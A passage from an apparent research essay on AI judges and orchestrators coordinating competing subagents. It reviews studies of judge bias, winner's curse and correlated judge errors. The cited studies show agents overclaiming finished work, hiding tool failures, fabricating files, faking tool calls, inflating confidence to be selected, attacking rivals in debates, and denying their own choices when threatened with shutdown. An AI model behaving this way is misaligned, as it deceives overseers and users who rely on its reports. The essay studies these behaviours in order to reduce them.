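The peers' answers also changed the judging, but in opposite directions for different judges. In Guerra and colleagues' statistical model of the TruthfulQA ratings, six correct peers multiplied the odds that Mistral 7B would give a higher rating by about 1.9, and six wrong peers divided them by the same factor. Gemma's odds fell by about 28 percent with correct peers and rose with wrong ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini moved in the same direction as Gemma. Perhaps Mistral took the peers' agreement as evidence while Gemma used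 their answers as a standard of comparison. The analysis can't settle this because Guerra and colleagues didn't check whether the rated answer agreed with the peers.

The peers were scripted and the questions were factual, so the effect sizes may not carry over to patches. The disagreement in direction is more important, because whether A gains or loses by appearing next to two weaker patches could depend on which model is judging.

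### Twelve models mark one another

Despite these errors, AI judges can be quite accurate about which models are better overall. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote 35 questions. Every model answered all 420 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 10. They scored the answers three times, once with the answers shuffled and the model names visible, once with the names hidden and the order fixed, and once with the answers shuffled and the names hidden. The final ranking used the 55,440 scores that the models gave one another in the third round.

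To compare scores with accuracy, Margalit and colleagues repeated the procedure on 264 TruthfulQA questions and 611 math problems with known answers. A model's average score from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on the math problems. The scores models gave themselves correlated with accuracy at only 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but the gap is a good reason not to let subagents grade their own work.

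The biases also appeared on the 420 questions, where most models gave their own answers higher marks than their peers gave those answers. The model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when it was shuffled, but the same model always came first in the fixed order, so the gap may partly reflect that model. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Some judges were much harsher than others, but correcting for this hardly changed the ranking.

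An orchestrator has a harder job because it must choose among answers to a single task, and errors that average out over hundreds of questions could easily decide that choice. One of the researchers graded 540 of the answers by hand, and these grades correlated with the average peer scores at only 0.52. The models in the study also weren't trying to win. Margalit and colleagues point out that even when self-scores are left out, an agent can improve its rank by marking down its competitors.

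### One judge for everyone

When several subagents share a judge, every agent that finds a weakness in that judge can benefit from it. Suppose a confident closing message adds 1 point to any score. In the earlier two-agent example, 1 point raises the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. If only B discovers this, B wins about 60 percent of the time with a patch no better than A's.

If A also discovers the closing message, both scores end up a point higher and each agent again wins half the time. The ranking is as accurate as before, but both reports now end with unearned confidence. An agent that dropped the message would win only about 40 percent of the time, so neither can gain by stopping. If writing the message uses tokens that would otherwise go to testing, both patches also get worse, but the decline doesn't show in the ranking because it affects both.

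If subagents A and B had separate judges with unrelated biases, a trick that worked on A's judge wouldn't help B. But A and B might then get different scores just because one judge was harsher, an unfairness that a shared judge avoids.

A judge's weakness can also affect the result when no agent is looking for it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges evaluated 16 solutions to each of a set of programming problems, and automated tests checked their favorites. No model was trained to please the judge, but judges from several model families still scored their favorites too high or too low compared with the test results. The direction of the error depended on whether the prompt asked for strict or lenient judging.

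### Why the winner's score is too high

Selection inflates the winner's score even if the judge is unbiased and the agents don't act strategically. Suppose two patches are equally good and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The patch with the higher error wins, and its score is on average about 0.56 too high. The highest error tends to grow with the number of agents, so the average inflation rises to 1.03 with four agents and 1.54 with ten.

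In the two-agent example, the error in each score had a standard deviation of about 2.8. The winner's score would therefore be about 1.6 points too high, although each agent did only 1 point of work.

Real differences in quality make the problem smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, κ the figure for equal agents (0.56, 1.03 or 1.54), and h² the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. The winner's expected score is then σκ above the average. That lead consists of h²σκ from real differences and (1 − h²)σκ from luck.

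| Number of agents | Overstatement if all are equally good | Overstatement if quality varies as much as noise | Winner's real lead over the average in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Choosing the top score is still sensible, since with ten agents of varying quality the winner really is 1.09 points better than average. But the winning score is higher than the work deserves, so an orchestrator that passes it to the user overstates the result even if every subagent reported honestly.

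Merging a patch only if it seems to improve the code doesn't solve this. Suppose a patch makes the code 1 point worse and the noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The patch will look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

If random noise is the only source of error, scoring the winner again with independent noise gives a score that is right on average, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. But if the judge is biased toward confident reports, a second score from the same judge would repeat that bias.

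### How well the remedies work

To deal with position bias, developers can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree. Among the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, 55 percent of pairs got a different winner when the order changed, and for Gemma it was 79 percent. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate above half, because if a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. Position must have strongly influenced Gemma's verdicts, and choosing the first answer about 88 percent of the time would produce the observed rate. Judging in both orders cancels the bias, but it doubles the number of judgments and turns most of Gemma's pairs into ties. For a longer list, shuffling turns the bias into judge noise by giving every subagent the same chance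 of the favored place.

Hiding names removes the effect of labels but not the effect of recognizable habits. In the study by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier given only the lists of story ingredients identified the model responsible about half the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Keeping old scores out of the prompt is also easy, and it is safer than telling the judge to ignore them. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both a warning of that kind and step-by-step reasoning, and neither reduced the overall effect on scores in the case they tested.

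Hiding rivals' answers from the judge is harder to justify, because Landesberg's judge was more useful when it compared answers directly. As a compromise, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate each answer alone and then report whether seeing the others changes its rating.

Using several judges looks more promising if they err independently, since their errors should then cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences were related, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli measured ρ at 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.1, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above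 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2 percent of the time and the panel 77.7 percent. Disagreeing with most people about an ambiguous sentence may not be an error, but Kohli also found about two effective votes when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

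Newer judges are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes carried as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent in independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was still right slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, 91.5 percent of the time compared with 93.3 percent. The mixed panel did better on a second set of pairs, about safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language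 models and a different kind of judge.

Some evidence favors panels. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank one another's anonymous answers, then combined the rankings into the order that contradicted the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. On one set of questions, this order correlated with a human ranking of the models at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. Yu describes panels whose members debate in different roles. One of these panels improved agreement with people by roughly 10 to 16 percent over a single judge. Kohli notes that an earlier favorable result compared the panel with the average judge instead of the best one. This is a fair criticism, but a developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still be safer with a panel.

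Awuni and colleagues also found that a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Because judges share so many errors, a report that wrongly convinces one will often convince the others.

Giving the judge something to check the work against may help more than adding more judges. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave answers known to be correct an average of 3.9 and answers known to be wrong 2.3. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. Most orchestrators have no correct answer to consult, but they can try to produce one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had judges commit to their own solution before judging, which helped every judge that could solve the problems but hurt a small one that couldn't. For the logout bug, the orchestrator could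 look for the cause itself before reading the three reports, though it would then do much of the work it had meant to delegate.

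## Inflated self-reports

Subagent B ran its test twenty times and called the logout fix fully verified. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define this kind of overclaiming without reference to motives. An agent overclaims if its final report asserts an action or a level of completion that its own records contradict, regardless of the quality of its work. For example, an agent that reads 60 of 100 files is overclaiming if it reports reading all 100, even if the other 40 were fine, but not if it reports reading 60, however many problems it misses.

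In an honest error, the agent's conclusion is wrong but its report matches its records. This would have been the case if the logs had pointed to a slow server and B had blamed the server. Fabrication goes further than overclaiming because the agent also creates false evidence, such as a log of 150 test runs that never took place. Flattery makes no claim about the work, so records of the work can't refute it. For example, B might praise the orchestrator's own theory of the bug.

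Agents that overstate their results have often done real work. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had used the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived. The sample leaves out overclaims that no user noticed, which may differ from the ones users caught.

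### Adding presentation to the contest

In the two-agent contest, each agent did about 1 point of work for a prize gap of 10, where q points of work take q²/2 units of effort. Suppose each agent can also add p points to its score through presentation, which takes p²/4 units of effort. A point of presentation then takes less effort than a point of work. The judge sees only the total, q + p, plus noise.

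An extra point from either source raises an agent's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, which is worth about 1. The agent therefore adds presentation until its marginal cost, p/2, reaches 1:

D·g(0) = p/2, so p ≈ 2

The condition for work is the same as before, so work stays at about 1, but each agent now scores 3 on average. As with the confident closing message, the ranking doesn't change and neither agent can gain by being the only one to stop. Each agent's expected payoff falls from 4.5 to 3.5 because presentation subtracts 1.

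The score is now a very poor measure of the work. The winner's score averages about 4.6, of which 1 point comes from the work, 2 from presentation and 1.6 from luck. An orchestrator could not use that score to decide whether the patch was good enough to merge.

The ranking is unaffected only because the agents exaggerate equally. If A never exaggerates, B settles on about 1.8 points of presentation and wins about 67 percent of the time, even though its patch is no better than A's. Both also do slightly less work, about 0.9 points each, because fewer contests are close.

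A piece rate of 1 per point would also lead each agent to add 2 points of presentation, so in this model a contest produces no more overclaiming than individual rewards of the same strength.

### Agents without rivals

Smyth and colleagues gave agents five review tasks of at least 100 files each, including a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release some software. The 12 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nearly all did each task 20 times. A file counted as opened if the output of the agent's tools included a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5 percent, it didn't mention the unopened files.

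The false claims concealed failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77 percent, but they had warned their users. The researchers made the tasks large because smaller ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

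A second experiment is closer to an orchestrator working with subagents. Six Claude and GPT models did the same tasks, with instructions to either use subagents for substantial parts of the review or use none. Each condition had 600 runs.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
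| False claims of a complete review, among all reviews | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| False claims of a complete review, among incomplete ones | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| No mention of the gap, among incomplete reviews | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Gap admitted, among incomplete reviews | 19.3% | 6.2% |

Subagents made the reviews better, and overclaiming fell by half, mainly because fewer reviews were incomplete. But reports on the reviews that stayed incomplete became less open, and the number that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12. This comparison is not quite fair to the subagents, because these reviews may have been the hardest ones, or may have lacked only a file or two that was easy to overlook.

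The experiment also measured what the main agent told the user, not what the subagents told the main agent. If a subagent wrongly said it had read its share of the files, the main agent may have repeated the claim in good faith. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Their results don't show how many false claims came from a subagent.

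Agents also conceal failure when a task is impossible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. When every attempt to open a file returned an error, the agents answered without mentioning the problem 62.5 percent of the time on average, ranging from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. When asked to download and analyze a file that didn't exist, agents wrote a fake file and presented it as the real one in 45 percent of cases. GPT-5 never did this, but it concealed the file-opening errors 62.5 percent of the time.

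Some of the concealment depended on how the user asked for the answer. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When that requirement was removed, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two other models. If an orchestrator has subagents fill in a form, the form should probably include a space for what went wrong.

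In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents that had failed reported success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, agents can end a run by recording either "success" or "fail," and automatic tests then check the apps' databases. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The models were old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, and the figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. Newer models made false claims of success less often on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but still made them in 45 to 48 percent of failed airline and retail tasks.

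The agents in these three studies had no rivals, so competition isn't necessary for overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but don't test, two ways training could have produced it. Graders may have rewarded reports that merely looked successful. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, in which case training never taught them the difference between finishing a task and saying that they had.

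### Why judges miss false success

A judge that detected overclaiming could penalize it, but Advani found that language models were poor at detecting it. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read transcripts of customer-service tasks under several sets of instructions. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real success. The best combination of judge and instructions did so 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving judges the full task specification didn't improve on that.

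The judges tended to treat confident closing statements as evidence that the agent had finished. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent said it could not do the task. In roughly 70 to 82 percent of pairs, the judges rated the honest agent as more likely to have failed, even though both had failed. An agent that admitted failure would therefore usually lose to one that failed and claimed success.

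On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions and seemed to take long, complicated sequences as a sign of success, even when the sequences only read information and never changed anything. One judge improved when told that reading alone could not complete such tasks, but it still performed close to chance.

### Whether competition adds to it

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents report their confidence when selection depends on those reports. Six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed material to answer a web query and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. The two agents that stated the highest confidence would be selected. The researchers then asked the agents to restate their confidence in the same proposals, either neutrally or after explaining that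 selection brought a benefit.

The promised benefit raised stated confidence by 0.218 over the neutral request, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that would otherwise have fallen short of the cutoff, 95.8 percent reported enough confidence to cross it. The agents had the same information in both cases, so this is good evidence that a reward for selection can make language models inflate their reports. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rivalry, because no group of agents could earn the same reward by reaching a fixed mark. The agents were also reporting confidence, which is easier to adjust than a claim about how many tests they ran.

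A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of the agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grew with the square of the exaggeration, while an agent received the full benefit of selection as soon as it reached the cutoff. An agent 0.1 below the cutoff could reach it with an expected penalty of only 0.01, so exaggeration still benefited agents that had narrowly missed selection.

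*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports that language models playing competing merchants often invented facts about their products, even when told to be honest. Under pressure to win, the rate of fabrication was 43 to 93 percent across six wordings of the honesty instruction, compared with 82 to 99 percent without one. The only wording that helped much was a warning about a penalty to the merchant's reputation, and it worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemma or Llama. In the study by Guo and colleagues, where there was no competition, instructions to avoid guessing and report problems cut concealment from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent in three models. It is tempting to conclude that competition makes honesty instructions less effective, but the tasks and models were too different to support that. (The debates that Ma and colleagues staged, in which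 agents boast in reply to one another, raise a separate problem.)

No experiment described here compares the same agents on the same task under individual and competitive rewards of equal strength. That comparison is needed to measure how much rivalry adds to overclaiming.

### What people do under tournament pay

Economists have made similar comparisons with people, although the rewards are not always equally strong. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) had 119 participants search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. The participants counted their own solutions and believed nobody could catch them lying. Under a piece rate, they earned one dollar per reported solution. In a tournament, they earned two dollars per reported solution if they reported more than a randomly chosen partner, and nothing otherwise. Forty-five percent overstated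 their results under the piece rate, compared with 63 percent in the tournament. Participants also solved fewer grids in the tournament.

The winner's doubled pay may explain some of this difference. People who did the tournament first lied more under both schemes than those who did it second, and their lying differed less between the schemes. Faravelli and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, by Schwieren and Weichselbaumer, that found no overall difference in how many people cheated.

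Suspicion that a rival is cheating may drive exaggeration more than the prize does. In Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, participants rolled a die in private 24 times and reported the results. They exaggerated more in a tournament than under a piece rate, but the difference almost disappeared when a computer reported the rival's rolls, so that the rival couldn't cheat. In the contest model, B adds 2 points of presentation against a rival that exaggerates and 1.8 against an honest one, so the model doesn't predict such a large drop. Participants may have exaggerated partly because they didn't want to lose to someone who cheated. It would be easy to test whether subagents report more honestly when told that the system has verified their rivals' claims.

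Replacing the contest with a pass mark would remove a subagent's reason to sabotage rivals, but it could give the subagent a stronger reason to overclaim. In an anagram experiment, *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* found significantly more overclaiming when pay depended on reaching a target than under a piece rate or a tournament. This is probably because someone one word short of the target can gain the whole bonus with one false word. The agents just below the cutoff in the study by Zhou and colleagues were in a similar position.

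Spreading the prizes has a similar drawback. In maze-solving tournaments run by Freeman and Gelber (2010), participants solved the most mazes and misreported the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. The division that Drugov and Ryvkin recommend, with a prize for every rank except the last, might therefore produce more overclaiming as well as more work.

Tournaments seem to make people misreport more than piece rates do, but not in every experiment. People also vary in how much they dislike lying, and it isn't clear that language models have a similar dislike.

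### Checking claims against the system

The obvious remedy is to compare an agent's report with what happened. In the contest example, suppose checks raise the cost of presentation from p²/4 to 2p², because exaggerations have to pass inspection. The marginal cost becomes 4p, so each agent adds only about 0.25 points of presentation. Work stays at about 1, and the average score falls from 3 to 1.25, most of which reflects real work. Each agent's expected payoff also rises, from 3.5 to about 4.4.

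The best evidence for this remedy comes from Advani's comparison of customer-service tasks. In a set of telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, and false successes made up 3 percent of failures, compared with 45 to 48 percent for airline and retail tasks. But the telecom tasks were a single set with 15 false successes, and they also differed from the other tasks in other ways. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis.

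An orchestrator can make some checks without relying on a model's judgment. Smyth and colleagues used a program to find files that an agent had never opened, by searching the record of each run for lines from each file. For the logout bug, a program could count B's test runs and find 20, but someone would still have to know that 20 were too few.

Other checks require interpretation, which newer models can do well. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work and detailed guidance on common kinds of false claim. The model caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When they gave it the same records but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers scored the model against their own labels, so errors in those labels could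 have affected both results.

A check has to test the specific claim the agent made. The 225 tests in the earlier case did pass, but they couldn't show that the agent had uploaded its work to the right place. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had passed on the version from before the fix.

Agents must also be unable to alter the records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents expected a scorer to read the records of their work. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A subagent's own account of its test runs is therefore weaker evidence than a log kept by the system that ran them.

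Penalizing only false statements may encourage omissions. When Smyth and colleagues required the use of subagents, explicit overclaiming became less common among incomplete reviews, but failing to disclose that the review was incomplete became more than twice as common. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete reviews but didn't disclose the gap in 66 percent. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. The same patch should earn the same credit however it is reported, but an accurate report should score higher than one that exaggerates or one so cautious that it hides real progress.

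If checking every result takes too many resources, the orchestrator can check a random sample. Zhou and colleagues design a scheme that checks some agents' results, including those of agents not selected, and gives each checked result extra weight to make up for the ones it skips. The scheme also cancels the benefit of being selected, so agents benefit only from accuracy. With a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report, agents that should have missed the cutoff crossed it 2.1 percent of the time under a simple version of this scheme, compared with 75.3 percent when only inaccuracy was penalized.

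The scheme requires the designer to know exactly how much an agent benefits from being selected. If the true benefit is even slightly larger than the amount canceled, agents near the cutoff again gain by exaggerating. Sparse checks also make rewards erratic. If the system checks each of six agents with 10 percent probability, it checks nobody in about 53 percent of rounds.

Some claims can't be checked. Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they first collected, because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. A test can show that a patch worked, but not always that the subagent's explanation of the bug was right. The orchestrator may have no access to an outside company's system, and a research report may rest on judgments that no database contains. Other claims concern conditions that haven't occurred yet. Subagent A said it could not try its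 fix on a slow connection. If the orchestrator can't create one either, A's caveat is the only sign that the patch still needs that test.

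## Escalation when agents are told that only one can win

The three subagents in the logout story never read one another's reports. Suppose the orchestrator instead lets them debate. B writes that its fix is fully verified, and C answers that its own fix is the only stable one. B replies that C's patch is a fraud, and C warns that B's patch will bring down the whole site. This is escalation, in which each agent answers its rivals' claims or attacks with stronger ones.

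B's opening claim was a one-off boast, because it didn't respond to another agent. Unlike escalation, useful criticism gives the judge something to check. If A points out that twenty clean runs prove little about a bug that appears once in fifty, the orchestrator can check the arithmetic. "C's patch is a fraud" gives it nothing to check, even though the patch does hide the bug.

An experiment has to measure boasting round by round to find out whether agents are escalating, because agents with a high average may have boasted just as much in the first round. In the contest model, an agent exaggerates only slightly more against a rival that exaggerates than against an honest one, so agents would go almost straight to their final level. A spiral needs a stronger reaction. Suppose each agent starts with 1 point of exaggeration, and in every later round uses 1 point plus s times its rival's amount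 from the round before. If s is 0.5, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and levels off at 2. If s is 1.2, it runs 1, 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and never levels off.

### The Hunger Game Debate

The best-known experiment on this question is the Hunger Game Debate, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2025. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) proposed answers to the same question over several rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that they were in the zero-sum game mentioned earlier, where one would win and the losers would be removed, but that completing the task came first. For comparison, the same models also debated without the competitive prompt.

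The three tasks were searching for the answer to a difficult factual question, writing a research proposal on an open question, and writing a short essay arguing for a given position. A language model then scored each text from 0 to 4 on boasting, inflammatory tone, personal attack and flattery. The over-competition score is the average of the four.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | One-winner prompt | One-winner prompt with fair judge |
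|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasion: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasion: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The averages combine tasks with different results. On research questions, boasting rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and personal attack from 0.06 to 1.59, while the tone stayed fairly calm. On persuasion, inflammatory tone also rose, from 0.24 to 1.62. Flattery fell slightly on all three tasks, perhaps because no judge took part in the discussion.

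In a debate about surveillance, one agent dismissed its rivals' plans as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric." In the same passage, it reasonably objected that companies could avoid a rival's proposed tax by moving abroad. Both remarks would probably count as attacks under the scoring instructions, which define aggression to include treating a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior. Some of the increase may be legitimate criticism in harsher language. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because agents in the ordinary debate could also criticize one another and scored close to zero.

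The fall in factuality is more worrying because it concerns the work itself. A language model measured factuality by extracting the claims in each text, searching the web for evidence and rating each claim as false, partly true or true. This measure may overlap with the boasting score, though, because a claim too grand to verify would raise the boasting score and a search would be unlikely to find support for it.

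Persuasion debates also tended to drift off topic. Ma and colleagues found that the similarity between an agent's answers and the assigned topic changed over the rounds in 81 percent of cases under the one-winner prompt, compared with 15 percent in ordinary debates. This fits the idea that agents were answering one another instead of the question. But on research questions the figure fell from 25 to 17 percent, even though boasting and attacks increased sharply.

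A group of ten models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved much like the group of four. Its over-competition scores were somewhat lower, at 0.11, 0.89 and 0.92 on the three tasks. Ma and colleagues didn't report an ordinary debate among all ten, and several of the added models were more restrained than the original four, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of group size.

### Why tasks without a checkable answer fared worse

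The over-competition score nearly tripled on factual search and rose more than fourfold on the two open tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents had nothing to converge on when there was no correct answer. In a search for a person's name, good evidence can end the argument, and a rival gains little by calling its own answer revolutionary, but no such discovery can end an argument about the best privacy policy.

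The contest model points the same way, since agents exaggerate less when the judge can check their claims.

The type of writing may also matter. Persuasive essays often contain emotional language, and research proposals often contain claims about their own importance. The one-winner prompt may have amplified what the models already tend to write in those forms. A fairer experiment would use one kind of task, such as fixing bugs, and vary only whether the judge can run the tests.

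### Three kinds of judge

Ma and colleagues then added judges to the discussion. A fair judge scored every proposal after each round and told the whole group what was wrong with it. This lowered the over-competition score on every task and reduced attacks more than boasting. On research questions, the score for personal attack fell from 1.59 to 0.18, while the score for boasting fell from 2.62 to 1.76.

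The fair judge, which had no favorites, also halved accuracy on factual search, from 0.20 to 0.10. In the ten-model group, accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents agree too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search requires. Another possible explanation is that the judge was instructed to rate each answer's likely accuracy, completeness, clarity and confidence, but was not given the correct answer. A confident wrong answer could therefore have scored better than a hesitant right one.

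Another judge was told to favor one agent and to praise that agent's proposals whatever their quality. Flattery increased markedly, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and two models boasted slightly more. Attacks and inflammatory language still decreased, so some of the fair judge's benefit may have come from the presence of a commentator rather than from the judge's fairness.

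In the last variant, the agents voted after each round to remove the one with the worst proposal. On the two open tasks, this worked about as well as the fair judge, with average over-competition scores of 0.59 on research questions and 0.70 on persuasion. Part of the improvement may have come from removing Claude Opus 4, which Ma and colleagues describe as the most inflammatory debater under the one-winner prompt. It was voted out first in every debate on research questions.

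The votes are the best evidence on escalation because Ma and colleagues scored them by round, again from 0 to 4.

| Behavior in the votes | Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Research questions | 1.44 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Aggression | Persuasion | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| Stated desire to win | Research questions | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Stated desire to win | Persuasion | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
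| Scapegoating | Research questions | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Scapegoating | Persuasion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Scapegoating here means voting against a rival to protect oneself rather than because its proposal is worse. It grew steadily but remained low. Aggression was high from the start, rose in the second round and then stopped rising, which looks more like the sequence that levels off. The third round is hard to interpret because only two agents were left and each could vote only against the other, so almost any vote looks self-serving.

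### Which part of the prompt matters

The one-winner prompt combined a contest, a single winner, an evaluator who would choose that winner, and removal for everyone else. Ma and colleagues didn't test these separately, so their results can't show which of them made the agents more aggressive. Nobody seems to have repeated the debates with newer models, which matters because the original models varied widely in competitiveness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive on all three tasks and ChatGPT-4o was among the least, while GPT-5, one of the most capable, was fairly restrained.

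Asking the models about their own behavior gives inconclusive results. When Ma and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it had lost, it accepted removal every time in the four-model group, but in the ten-model group it named another agent as more deserving of removal in 92 percent of cases.

Two other experiments varied the stakes while keeping the task the same. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play a version of twenty questions. Each model secretly picked an object from a short list and answered questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation several times and asked each copy about a different object. An honest model should say yes in exactly one copy, so a model that says no in all of them has denied its own choice.

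No model denied its choice when the prompt gave only the rules. When the prompt explained how the model could lose, no model did so in more than 1.3 percent of games. When the prompt said that losing meant immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied its choice in 27 percent of games and Qwen3-235B in 42 percent, while GPT-4o still never did.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a larger set of models, several of them newer. Each agent chose a meme about a news event and an online community to post it in, and earned karma points from simulated upvotes. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or calls for violence, and the prompt included a warning that the platform might remove such memes. In the high-pressure version, where an agent that missed its karma target would leave the simulation, the average share of harmful choices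 across ten models rose from 43 to 58 percent.

To find out why, Sakib and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time for three of the models. Demanding as much karma as possible had no clear effect, and neither did threatening language or a higher target without removal. Adding the removal rule in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase was 1 to 17 percentage points). Harsher wording added little to the rule's effect.

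These results suggest that the line about removal caused much of the escalation in the Hunger Game Debate. They don't prove it, because the agents in both experiments had no rivals, and neither a false denial nor a harmful meme is an attack on a competitor. An easy test would be to rerun the debate without the line. A second version could keep the line but let every agent that met a fixed standard stay, which would separate the effect of the threat from the effect of competition.

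Instructions about what to value can also matter. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared the fish in a simulated lake could vote to exile one another or themselves. Telling them that the rules allowed exile, or that exile did no harm, had little effect on their votes against peers. A note about duty to the community raised their willingness to leave by about 36 percentage points but changed their willingness to remove a peer by only 6. An appeal to the common good might therefore make subagents more self-sacrificing without making them much less willing to remove rivals.

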